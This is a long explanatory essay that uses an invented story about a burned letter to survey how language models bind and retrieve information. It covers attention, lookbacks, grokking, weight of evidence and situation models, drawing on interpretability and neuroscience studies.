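To compare a query with a key, the model multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. It then divides this dot product by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. If the entries were independent random numbers with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the dot product would typically be about √d in size, or about 11 for vectors with 128 entries. Scores that large would probably slow down training, because small changes in them would barely affect the output of softmax.

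Suppose a model has read the Mara story, followed by "Where did Mara leave the letter? In the". At the last position, it compares its query with the keys of all the positions so far. To keep the arithmetic short, consider only "drawer" in the opening sentence, "stove" and "home", and suppose that their scores after division by √d are 3, 1 and 0. These scores are invented. Softmax raises e, which is about 2.718, to the power of each score, giving 20.09, 2.72 and 1. It then divides each result by the total, 23.80. The weights are therefore about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the model uses them to combine the three values:

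output = 0.84 × v(drawer) + 0.11 × v(stove) + 0.04 × v(home)

After one more multiplication, the model adds this output to the vector at the last position, where it can make "drawer" a more likely next token.

A database returns a matching record or reports that there is none, but attention always returns a blend. If "drawer" scored 6 instead of 3, its weight would rise to 0.99 and the blend would be almost an exact copy of the information from "drawer". The weights must sum to one even when the text doesn't contain the answer, for example when someone asks what colour the letter was.

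The formula doesn't explain why "drawer" should get the highest score. A longer story might mention several drawers, so the key at this one has to reflect that Mara left a letter in it. Researchers call such a connection between items in a text *binding*.

### Pointers and addresses in stories about beliefs

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies binding in short stories about two people who each fill a container. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The researchers ask a model what one character believes a container holds. If the story doesn't say that Bob can observe Carla, he has no belief about what is in her cup, and the correct answer is "unknown". The prompt explains these rules.

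The researchers tested fifteen models and examined the internal workings of the three that scored above 80% both with and without sentences about who can observe whom. The table shows these three, followed by three of the others.

| Model | Accuracy without sentences about observation | Accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88.3% | 97.0% |
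| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.2% | 91.2% |
| OLMo-2-32B-Instruct | 81.4% | 67.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.2% | 31.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 52.7% | 38.8% |

In the three successful models, Prakash and colleagues found a procedure that they call a *lookback*. It works like a cloakroom ticket torn in two, with one half pinned to the coat and the other given to the owner, who later exchanges it for the coat. The model copies one piece of reference information to two positions. One copy, the *address*, lies next to the *payload*, which is information that may be useful later. The other copy, the *pointer*, goes to a later position. The pointer shapes that position's query and the address shapes the key, so a match between them produces a high attention score, and the value then carries the payload to the pointer's position.

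To answer what Carla believes the cup contains, the model performs two lookbacks:

1. As it processes the story, it marks each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Carla, the cup and the coffee are all second.
2. The vector at "coffee" collects the marks for Carla and the cup, which form an address. Next to them is the payload, a mark that means "second drink".
3. When the question arrives, copies of the marks for Carla and the cup reach the last position and act as a pointer. They match the address at "coffee", and attention brings back "second drink".
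4. "Second drink" now acts as a pointer itself. It leads attention to "coffee" again, and this time attention brings back the word.

Prakash and colleagues tested this description with *interchange interventions*. They ran the model on two stories and replaced activations in the original story's run with the corresponding activations from the other. The answer was coffee, the second drink, in the original story and tea, the first drink, in the other. When they copied the vector at the last position from a layer after layer 56 of Llama-3-70B, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the vector contained the answer itself. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model consistently answered "beer", the first drink in the original story. At those layers, the vector evidently contained something like "first drink" but not yet the name of a drink.

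The model needs another lookback when one character can observe another. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the correct answer about his belief changes from "unknown" to coffee. The researchers copied activations from stories with such a sentence into stories in which he could not observe her. Copying only the activations at that sentence changed the answer when they did it in layers 10 to 23, and copying only those at the question and answer changed it after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only when they copied both, as expected if a pointer and an address have to match. Prakash and colleagues have not established what the payload is, though they suspect it identifies the person observed. The clause about Mara watching Tom through the window would have to produce a similar update.

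The researchers intervened only on questions that the models had answered correctly, so the results describe successful retrieval. When the stories had three people, three containers and three drinks, the three models still succeeded on the version without observation, but none consistently solved the version with observation. The researchers also found preliminary signs of the same procedure in Llama-3-70B on BigToM, an existing collection of more varied stories. On those stories, however, the model encoded the marks in different parts of its activations, so it may have learned several similar procedures rather than one that works for any story.

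### Three routes to the same item

In a story with two people, position ("first" or "second") is enough to tell them apart. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested whether position is still enough in lists of up to 20 entries. It used nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and ten kinds of list, though only two models were tested on all ten.

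Suppose that in the original list Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In an altered list, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the vector at the last position from the altered run into the original run, just before the model would retrieve its answer. Each possible way of finding the answer then leads to a different word.

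| Route | What the copied vector identifies | Answer from the original list |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second entry | Jam, because Joe's entry is second |
| Lexical | Ann, the person in the question | Ale, because Ann loves ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie", through a pointer to it | Pie, because the list contains that word |

In lists of 20 entries, the positional route almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the smallest Gemma model's answers. Many other answers came from neighbouring entries, which suggests that the model had only imprecise information about position. The lexical and reflexive routes are more precise, since each points to a single entry. The results of Prakash and colleagues are compatible with the positional route being weak in the middle, because a two-person story has only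 a first and a last entry.

The order of the words affects which of the more precise routes a model can use. "Drawer" comes after "Mara" and "letter", so its vector can contain information about both, and the model can find it by the lexical route. If the question is who left the letter in the drawer, the answer is "Mara", which comes before "letter", so its vector contains nothing about the letter. The model can use the reflexive route instead, copying a pointer to "Mara" forward to "letter". When "letter" appears again in the question, the model copies the pointer there, then uses it at the last position to find "Mara".

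Gur-Arieh and colleagues found evidence for this difference by blocking attention between particular words. When they blocked a word in the question from drawing on its earlier mention and the token after it, accuracy on questions that need the reflexive route fell to 6%. In a test of the lexical route, accuracy was still 90% when they blocked the word's access to every item in the list.

They then combined the routes into one formula for the score of each possible answer:

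Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; p, σₚ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

Here Yᵢ is the score for entry i, and p, l and r are the entries that the positional, lexical and reflexive routes point to. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width, σₚ, depends on where p is in the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w determine how much each route contributes, and the lexical and reflexive weights vary with the entry.

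For the smallest Gemma model, the probabilities from this formula had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own, on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula that used only an exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than the 0.50 from giving every entry the same probability. Much of the improvement comes from blurring the position, since a bell curve without the other two routes already scores about 0.76. The 0.95 measures how similar the probabilities are, not the share of answers the formula predicts. The researchers had also deliberately made the routes disagree, whereas in ordinary text they usually point to the same item. When the researchers made two of the routes agree, the model consistently gave the answer those routes pointed to.

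A pointer fails when the item it refers to is missing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took a vector from a list in which the answer was "cod" and copied it into the model's processing of a list that didn't contain that word. Instead of answering "cod", the model relied on position, and its answers were scattered around the entry that the positional route pointed to. When they copied the vector from one layer later, the model did answer "cod", because it had already replaced the pointer with the word.

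Retrieval also becomes less reliable when a text contains a lot of irrelevant material. In the smallest Gemma model, small amounts of filler between the entries had little effect, but 10,000 tokens of it weakened the lexical route and erased almost all the positional information for the first half of the list, except for the first entry. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts. The Mara story is too short to cause this problem, but a model might well lose track of one letter in a long inventory of other people's drawers.

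### When the text does not contain the answer

A lookup can only return what the text contains. The story never mentions that the letter burned, so a model has to supply that step from what it learned in training. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced a comparable step in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or inferred that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas.

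A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes such steps hard to see. The researchers therefore trained a substitute model to imitate Claude's feed-forward layers with 30 million features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. In the substitute, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features and features for capitals then activated features that made "Austin" more likely.

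The researchers then tested this path on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, those for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude named the capitals of other states. Next they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found by replacing Dallas with Oakland in the same sentence. Claude answered "Sacramento". This is hard to explain if Claude had simply memorised that Austin follows the sentence about Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues report that shortcuts operated alongside the two-step path, so the right answer did not depend on that path alone.

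The main limitation is that the features belong to the substitute, not to Claude. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a substitute could produce the same outputs by a different mechanism. They still treat the Dallas experiment as the best available standard, because the researchers read the answer off the original model. They think this reduces the problem without removing it, since a badly wrong substitute would probably have failed to predict Claude's answers.

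Lindsey and colleagues took the substitute's attention weights from Claude and treated them as fixed, so their graph also does not explain why attention drew on one word and not another. They gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from these successes.

### Finding the right item and understanding the story

None of these experiments used the Mara story, but they offer a plausible explanation of how a model could answer a question about where she left the letter. "Drawer" ends a clause about Mara and the letter, and the question mentions both, so attention can match the question to that clause.

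Lookup explains less about why Mara opened the drawer. Prakash and colleagues state in their stories who can observe whom, while readers of ordinary stories often have to work it out. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2023 test by Tomer Ullman in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 could infer that the person would falsely believe the bag held chocolate, but it still attributed that belief to them when the bag was transparent and they could see the popcorn. Pi and colleagues later found that models made many fewer such errors when the text stated what a transparent bag implies. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so Ullman's result is weak evidence about current ones, but it illustrates that a lookup cannot supply information the text leaves out. If Mara's drawer had a glass front, she could see that it was empty without opening it, even though the text wouldn't state this.

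The model computes attention queries at every position in every layer, whether or not anyone has asked a question. The experiments on beliefs and lists all ended with an explicit question, but the model must have done some of the work before reaching it, because a later question cannot change the story's vectors. Prakash and colleagues suggest that a model in training cannot see the text that comes next, so storing information with an address is more useful than trying to answer every possible question in advance. If they are right, the model prepares for questions about Mara but does not work out many of the answers until someone asks.

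A model can sometimes work something out without being asked, because it needs to predict the next words. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to continue a rhyming couplet after a line that ended in "grab it", Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the next line. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. What comes after "opened the drawer" depends on whether the letter is there, so a model could work that out without a question too. The experiments on beliefs don't show whether it does, because they measured only how models answered questions.

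It is debatable whether a model that finds the right item has understood anything. Beckmann and Queloz think of understanding as grasping connections, so they have some reason to count binding as part of it. A model that binds the letter to the drawer has connected two things, and its answer depends on the connection. But making that connection can take very little knowledge of what the words mean. Someone who reads that Ann florps a dax and Joe florps a wug can correctly say who florps the wug without knowing what florping is. A model could find "drawer" in the same way, without its activations representing that a drawer is a place where Mara might later look for her letter.

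## Understanding as accumulated weight

No word in the Mara story means "burned", so a model cannot look up what happened to the letter. On the accumulated-weight account, it adds up many small contributions, and the total is its understanding of the story. The account is harder to assess than it sounds, because "weight" has several meanings in discussions of language models. Someone might say that a model's weights contain what it learned about paper and fire, that it gives "stove" a lot of weight as it reads, and that by the end the weight of the text favours a burned letter. All three claims could be true, but they concern different quantities.

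| Sense of "weight" | What it is | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | A number in one of the model's matrices | During training; it is the same for the Mara story and a recipe |
| Attention weight | The share of information that one token position draws from another | At every position and in every layer, as the model processes a text |
| Weight of evidence | A measure of how strongly some words favour one interpretation over another | With each new clause that bears on the question |

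Attention weights differ from evidence in two ways, though the two are easy to confuse because both seem to measure how much a word matters. Attention weights cannot be negative, so they cannot count against a conclusion. They also have to sum to one, so one word's weight can fall just because another word is added, whereas a piece of evidence doesn't become weaker when another turns up. In the earlier invented example, "drawer" had a weight of 0.84. If the story mentioned a second drawer with the same score, the weight of the first would fall to 0.46, although nothing about it had changed.

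Critics and admirers of language models can both confuse these senses and draw conclusions that do not follow without an account of how the model uses its parameters and the information that attention brings together. A critic may argue that because the parameters summarise statistics about words, the model's conclusion about Mara's letter must also be a statistic about words. An admirer may argue that a high attention weight on "stove" proves that the model took the stove as evidence of burning.

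### Learning meaning from neighbouring words

The idea that we can estimate a word's meaning from the words around it is older than language models. Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, quotes the linguist J. R. Firth, who wrote in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps!" Suppose a researcher counts how often three words occur near three others, with these invented results:

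| | Near "post" | Near "open" | Near "hot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| letter | 40 | 30 | 1 |
| parcel | 35 | 25 | 1 |
| stove | 0 | 10 | 50 |

The researcher can treat the rows as vectors and compare their directions. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means nothing in common, "letter" and "parcel" score almost exactly 1, and "letter" and "stove" score 0.14. Even someone who has never seen any of these things could tell from the counts that letters are more like parcels than like stoves.

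A language model doesn't keep a table of this kind. During training it predicts the next token of a text, and an algorithm then adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. In its simplest form, the adjustment is:

new value = old value − η × g

Here g measures how fast the error would grow if the parameter increased, and η is a small step size. A parameter's final value is therefore its starting value plus a very large number of small adjustments, and in this sense training is a process of accumulation. Durt calls the text around a word its *co-text*, to distinguish it from the wider context of situations and behaviour in which people use language. He describes trained parameters as patterns abstracted from a great many co-texts.

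The charge that such a model has "only statistics" is best known from a 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues, who called language models "stochastic parrots". In Durt's summary, the charge is that the models repeat fragments of text without understanding what they mean. He agrees that they don't understand meaning, but objects that repeating fragments would not explain how they respond sensibly to a prompt.

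Beckmann and Queloz describe the most literal version of the charge, in which a model tallies how often each word follows a given sequence, such as "dog" or "cat" after "The best pet is a". A table of such tallies would not work for the Mara story. To use "stove" to predict what follows the last word, the table would need to cover eleven-word sequences. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 5 × 10⁵¹ of these, and almost none has ever occurred in a text.

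A more plausible version is that models rely on many shallow correlations, which may well be true of some models and some tasks. But "only statistics" can mean either that a model learned from statistics, as every language model did, or that it contains nothing except statistics about its training examples. The second claim does not follow from the first, and a very small network is a counterexample.

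### A network that stopped relying on memorised answers

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network of the same general type as a language model to add whole numbers modulo 113. This is like addition on a clock with hours numbered from 0 to 112. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is one full turn plus 13, so the answer is 13. The researchers represented each number as an arbitrary symbol and never gave the network the rule. They trained it on about 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing. Its published dimensions imply about 227,000 parameters, more than enough to memorise the training answers.

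At first, the model memorised the training pairs. It soon answered all of them correctly but did badly on the test pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*, after a word for deep understanding in a novel by Robert Heinlein. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

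Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network found its answers:

1. It converts each number a into an angle, w × a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It represents the angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It combines the angles for a and b with rules from trigonometry, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
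4. It does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores.

The last step is necessary because one value of k does not separate the candidates clearly. For 55 + 71 with k = 14, the correct answer, 13, scores 1 and its neighbour, 14, scores 0.71. Adding the scores for all five values of k, with equal weight, gives 13 a total of 5 and 14 a total of about −2. So the network's general method also ends in a sum, but it differs from memorising because each term comes from a calculation that works for any pair of numbers.

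The researchers confirmed this by removing parts of the network's computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output increased the network's error significantly, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%. Blocking the ten directions in the network's activations that correspond to the sines and cosines of these frequencies raised the error to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

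They then examined earlier stages of training. For about the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers. From then until about pass 9,400, it developed the general method, but its results on the test pairs hardly changed. They improved suddenly only after that, as the network lost its memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise that the memorised answers added to the output. This noise hampered the general method until the memorised answers faded.

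The memorised answers faded because of *weight decay*, a training rule that continually shrinks every parameter towards zero. At the researchers' settings, a parameter loses about 0.1% of its value at each step, so one that received no other adjustment would keep only about 37% after 1,000 steps. The general method survived because it needs smaller parameters than the memorised answers do. The sum of the squared parameters fell sharply while the network was getting better at new problems, which doesn't fit well with the idea of learning as the accumulation of weight.

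*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) develops the idea that memorising and generalising mechanisms compete within a network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the trigonometric method in another type of network, which generates images and had learned to add numbers presented as pictures. But *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can learn modular addition in ways that don't depend on trigonometric rules.

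Grokking shows that a network trained on examples can contain more than a record of them. It is much weaker evidence about language models that read stories. Nanda and colleagues studied one narrow task with an exact rule, and their networks did not grok without weight decay or something similar. With enough training data, the networks generalized without a delay. Beckmann and Queloz, who count the small network's method as understanding of a principle, cite evidence that large language models also use several frequencies for ordinary addition. But large models also use cruder mechanisms, and no comparable analysis has shown which kind a model would use to work out what happened to Mara's letter.

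### The sum inside a model

When a trained model processes a text, it adds up vectors as well. With h₀ for the token's starting vector, and a and f for each layer's attention and feed-forward contributions, the residual stream after L layers is:

h_final = h₀ + (a₁ + f₁) + (a₂ + f₂) + … + (a_L + f_L)

The score of a possible next token is the dot product of this vector and another vector for that token, so it is also a sum, with one part from h₀ and one from each contribution. Most models rescale the final vector first, but this affects all the contributions alike.

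Adding to a token's score also resembles adding evidence, because after softmax the difference between two tokens' scores equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If a layer adds 0.7 to the score of "stove" and nothing to that of "drawer", it roughly doubles the odds of "stove" against "drawer". Researchers can follow this process with the *logit lens*, which treats the vector from an intermediate layer as if it were the final one and converts it into predictions. Beckmann and Queloz report that these predictions usually become more refined from layer to layer and do not change radically.

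However, these odds are about which token comes next, and a layer may raise the odds of "stove" because the grammar requires a noun. The layers are also not independent sources of evidence, since each works on what the earlier ones have added. If layer 20 repeats something from layer 5, the sum counts it twice, though the repetition adds no new information from the text.

Contributions can also cancel, because a later layer can add a vector that points the opposite way from an earlier one. Beckmann and Queloz write that each block of layers only adds information and doesn't erase any. This is true in the sense that the model carries the old vector forward, but they also describe how feed-forward layers can handle negation by weakening a feature. Other contributions make little difference. In the modular-addition network, Nanda and colleagues deleted everything in the final sum except what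 the feed-forward part had added, and the network's accuracy did not change.

### Adding up the evidence about the letter

The accumulated-weight account is clearest when it specifies a question for the evidence to settle. Suppose the question is whether the letter has been destroyed by the time Mara comes home. A reader could start with *prior odds*, which express how likely this was before Tom did anything. Each clause then has a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the clause is if the letter ends up destroyed than if it survives. The reader multiplies the odds by each ratio in turn or, equivalently, adds the logarithms:

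log(new odds) = log(prior odds) + log(ratio 1) + log(ratio 2) + …

Statisticians call the logarithm of a likelihood ratio the weight of evidence. The next table uses invented numbers and natural logarithms.

| Text so far | Likelihood ratio | Weight added | Total log-odds | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara left a letter in the drawer | None (prior) | None | −2.20 | 1:9 | 0.10 |
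| Tom put it in the stove | 6 | +1.79 | −0.41 | 2:3 | 0.40 |
| and lit it | 30 | +3.40 | +3.00 | 20:1 | 0.95 |

This version explains how a few words can overturn a conclusion. If the story went on to say that Tom snatched the letter out before the flames reached it, that clause might have a ratio of 1/2,000. The odds that the letter burned would fall from 20:1 to 1:100, no matter how many earlier words had suggested burning.

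The difficult part is finding the ratios. "Lit it" has a ratio of 30 only because Tom has just put the letter in a stove. If he had put it in his pocket and picked up a candle, we would learn almost nothing about the letter from the same words. To find the right ratio, a reader has to know what "it" could refer to, where the letter is, and what fire does to paper. Most of what we would normally call understanding goes into deciding what to add, since the addition itself is trivial.

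### How human readers update an estimate

Some psychologists think that people also revise an estimate of what is happening as they read each word. The Sentence Gestalt model, a small neural network that St. John and McClelland developed around 1990, represents this idea. *Ensemble Kalman filter for uncertainty in human language comprehension* (2025) describes the model as having two parts. An update network processes a sentence piece by piece, each time revising a set of activations called the "sentence gestalt", which represents its best current estimate of the event. A query network uses the gestalt to answer questions about the event, such as who performed the action.

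In 2018 Rabovsky, Hansen and McClelland used the model to explain the N400, an electrical response of the brain that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word. The response is larger when the word doesn't fit, as in "I take my coffee with cream and dog". They proposed that it reflects how much a word changes the reader's estimate of the event. *Decomposition of surprisal* (2024) gives their measure in a form equivalent to this:

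N400 ∝ Σ |activation after the word − activation before it|

The sum covers all the units of the gestalt. *Decomposition of surprisal* compares it with KL divergence, a measure of change in probabilities. With the invented figures for Mara's letter, KL divergence is 0.31 for "put it in the stove" and 0.71 for "lit it", so the second clause changes the estimate more than twice as much. A clause that saved the letter would also produce a large value. On this theory, the N400 therefore reflects how far the estimate has just moved, in either direction, and is a poor measure of how much evidence a reader has accumulated.

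*Tracking Lexical and Semantic Prediction Error Underlying the N400* (Lopopolo and Rabovsky, 2024) reports that the 2018 simulations reproduced sixteen known N400 effects. But the model had learned only a small artificial language, so researchers could not test it on the sentences people had read in experiments. Lopopolo and Rabovsky trained a larger version on ordinary text and compared it with recordings of people's brain activity during reading. They also tested *surprisal*, which measures how unexpected a word is to a network that predicts the next word. The model's measure and surprisal each predicted part of the N400 that the other did not. Supporters of a rival theory can cite *Strong Prediction*, which finds that surprisal from language models explains several N400 effects. The evidence is compatible with readers updating an estimate of the event being described, but some of the N400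 may come from expectations about words.

One of the sixteen effects points to a possible weakness in estimates of this kind. People show only a small N400 to "eat" in "Every morning at breakfast, the eggs would only eat", even though eggs don't eat. This is probably because breakfast, eggs and eating all fit a familiar event, so the word hardly changes the estimate. Together, the clues indicate the right topic but not who is eating what.

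### Keeping Mara's belief apart from the facts

Keeping only a single total for whether the letter has been destroyed causes a similar problem at the end of the Mara story. After "lit it", the probability is 0.95. Then Mara opens the drawer. In most stories, people who open a drawer to get something find it there, so a system with only this total could treat her action as evidence that the letter survived. If it gave the action a ratio of 1/4, the odds would fall from 20:1 to 5:1 and the probability to 0.83. But Mara was out when Tom burned the letter, so her action is evidence of what she believes and has almost no bearing on whether the letter was destroyed.

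The obvious remedy is a second total, for whether Mara expects to find the letter in the drawer. Each clause then needs two likelihood ratios, which are again invented:

| Clause | Ratio for "the letter is destroyed" | Ratio for "Mara expects to find it in the drawer" |
|---|---|---|
| Tom put it in the stove | 6 | 1 |
| and lit it | 30 | 1 |
| Mara opened the drawer | 1 | 3 |
| Added clause: Mara had watched Tom through the window | 1 | 1/100 |

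With two totals, the system can conclude that the letter is gone and that Mara doesn't know it. The ratios for Tom's actions in the last column are 1 because of the words "While she was out". Those words barely favour either conclusion by themselves, but they prevent what Tom does next from affecting Mara's expectations. They work as a rule about which evidence reaches which person, and adding to either total could not replace that rule.

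The number of totals also grows quickly. For a story with ten facts and three characters, a system needs ten totals for the facts, thirty for what each character believes about them, and another sixty for what each character thinks each of the others believes. It has to keep these totals separate but update them together when, for example, one character tells another what she saw.

Early networks that compressed a story into a running summary were bad at keeping such things apart. In *The relational processing limits of classic and contemporary neural network models*, Puebla, Martin and Doumas (2019) tested the 1992 Story Gestalt model, a relative of the Sentence Gestalt model that reads whole stories, and a 2015 translation network with an early form of attention. Both learned to answer questions about stories that followed five scripts, such as a visit to a restaurant. In one version of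 the training, characters called Lois and Albert never dined in the restaurant stories, though they played such roles elsewhere. The researchers then gave the networks a new story in which Lois tipped the waiter. They asked the networks about the tip, a question the networks could answer correctly just by repeating what the story stated.

In three tests, Puebla and colleagues changed who or what usually filled a role but kept the stories' structure the same. Each network scored below chance on at least one test. The researchers concluded that the networks could not represent a role, such as the person who tips, separately from whoever usually fills it. Both designs are older than today's language models, and the stories about Bob, Carla and their drinks have since provided evidence that some larger models do connect people to things in a text they have never seen. Still, the failures show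 how a system can go wrong when it relies on what usually happens in stories of a certain kind.

A defender of the accumulated-weight account could assign probabilities to whole situations instead of keeping separate totals. For example, the letter may have burned while Mara still expects to find it, or it may have burned and she knows. Each clause then raises the probability of some situations and lowers that of others, and the mathematics of evidence works as before. This is probably the best version of the account, but to select among situations by weight of evidence, the system must already be able to represent people, objects and beliefs in different combinations and work out how likely each clause would be in each of them.

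## Comprehension as a model of the situation described

On the main functional account of comprehension, to comprehend a text is to build a situation model of what it describes and to draw conclusions from that model. AI researchers usually call such a representation a *world model*. Yildirim and Paul, quoted by Chen and colleagues, define world models as "structure-preserving, behaviorally efficacious representations" of things, relations and processes in the real world. A representation is structure-preserving if its parts relate to each other as the things themselves do, much as a map preserves which streets meet, and behaviorally efficacious if it affects what the system does.

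Chen and colleagues also cite the philosopher James Woodward, who thinks that "grasping" a system ultimately means being able to answer the question "What if things had been different?" Someone who understands a system can anticipate what would change and what would stay the same if one part of it changed.

### What a model of the Mara story has to contain

A model of the Mara story has to represent the letter twice, once as it is and once as Mara believes it to be.

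| After this event | The letter in fact | The letter as Mara believes it to be |
|---|---|---|
| Mara leaves the letter in the drawer | Whole, in the drawer | Whole, in the drawer |
| Tom puts it in the stove and lights it | Burned, in the stove | Whole, in the drawer |
| Mara opens the drawer | Burned, in the stove | Missing from the drawer, whereabouts unknown |

In the middle row, Mara's belief is outdated. In the last row, it is only partly up to date, because she can tell from the empty drawer that the letter is gone but learns nothing about the fire. To fill in the right-hand column, a system again needs a rule about which events Mara learns about.

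The system also needs to represent causes. Without them, the table is a list of results that the system can't recalculate when something changes. Suppose Mara had engraved her message on a steel plate. The plate would survive the fire, but she would open the drawer as before. If a neighbour phoned to tell her what Tom had done, or if she watched him through the window, only her belief and her reason for opening the drawer would change. If she had taken the letter with her, Tom could not have burned it. In each case some entries change and the rest should stay the same. A system could change too many entries, for example by concluding from the phone call that the letter survived, because warnings in stories often prevent disasters.

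The entries could be spread over many brain cells or many activations rather than laid out in a table, as long as they play the right role. Neuroscientists and AI researchers have both looked for something that plays this role.

### Shallow and deep understanding in the brain

Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, propose that the human brain divides the work of comprehension between a core language system and other areas. The language system, a network of frontal and temporal areas in the left hemisphere, recognises words, works out how they fit together and produces an approximate meaning. They call this shallow understanding. Deep understanding requires the language system to export its results to other areas, which build models of minds, objects and places or contain perceptual and motor representations. They present this *exportation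 hypothesis* in an opinion article, as a proposal for others to test.

Part of their evidence that the language system is shallow is that its areas respond just as strongly to the nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sentence about Sally walking her dog in the park. This suggests that knowledge of the world does not constrain the meanings these areas compute. People with severe damage to these areas can also keep their conceptual knowledge. However, the system represents more than the exact words, since its representations are similar for paraphrases and for translations into other languages. In older psychological terms, the language system seems to reach about the level of the textbase.

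The best evidence for exportation concerns other people's minds. An area called the right temporo-parietal junction responds specifically when people think about thoughts and beliefs. In many studies, participants read a short passage and chose an ending, which required them to infer what a character believed. The wider network around this area responded strongly when the passage dealt with mental states. It did not respond this way during a logically similar task about a physical representation, such as a photograph that no longer matches the scene. The network also responds when people read without having to answer anything, and when they watch silent films about characters with beliefs. If the hypothesis is right, a reader of the Mara story should show this response once Tom has acted behind her back.

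There is less evidence for other brain systems. Regions involved in physical reasoning respond more to verbal problems about physical events than to those about social events, and preliminary evidence suggests that navigation areas respond to paragraphs about places. Hauk and colleagues reported that reading "lick", "pick" or "kick" activated parts of the motor cortex at or near those that control the mouth, arm or leg. Researchers still disagree about when such activity occurs and whether understanding depends on it. Nobody knows whether the area that responds to seeing faces also responds to a novelist's description of a face.

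According to Casto and colleagues, a convincing test would use a brain region with one specific function, since activity in a region with many functions could reflect any of them. The region should also respond to language with activity above its resting level. Researchers should locate it separately in each participant, because its position varies and a group average blurs it with neighbouring regions. Much past work averaged over groups, which limits what anyone can conclude from it.

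Even in a study that met all these conditions, a reader might activate the right region while trying and failing to form a model, as Casto and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure from people's behaviour how deeply they have understood something. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since a defender could say that anyone who understood a text without exportation had understood it only shallowly. Questions about steel plates and phone calls might provide a measure, because they test whether someone uses a situation model and assume nothing about where in the brain it is.

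The article treats early language models such as GPT-2 as the clearest examples of systems with only shallow understanding. They had mastered the rules and patterns of language but struggled to use it to do things in the world. Casto and colleagues do not draw the same conclusion about current models. They think the closest parallel to the human brain is a language model connected to separate components for vision, physics, logic and other minds. But they cite evidence that models trained only on text can develop specialised parts of their own, and they leave open whether deep understanding requires separate components. On a functional account, deep understanding does not require them, as long as something in the system functions as a situation model.

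### Keeping track of things in a text

Researchers often look for such a representation with a *probe*, a simple classifier that they train to read some property off a model's activations. A linear probe for whether the letter is in the drawer would calculate:

score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, and the probe learns w and b from labelled examples. A positive score means the letter is in the drawer.

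An early study of this kind, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), used texts about the contents of beakers and texts from simple adventure games. It tested whether probes could recover the state of each object from a language model, and it counted an object as correct only if the probe got every proposition about it right. The study reported that probes could do this for both language models it examined. But Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, note that later work attributed most of the reported accuracy to trivial cases.

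Drożdż and Heilbron gave people and models the same short stories, in which characters carry objects from place to place, and asked where one object ended up. The simplest stories had one object in one place, and the hardest that people read had three objects and three places, with the movements interleaved. From the simplest stories to the hardest, the 48 participants' accuracy fell from 87.2% to 65.0% when they answered in their own words, and from 89.0% to 76.0% when they chose between answers. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference, so the difficulty seems to come from the number of things to track.

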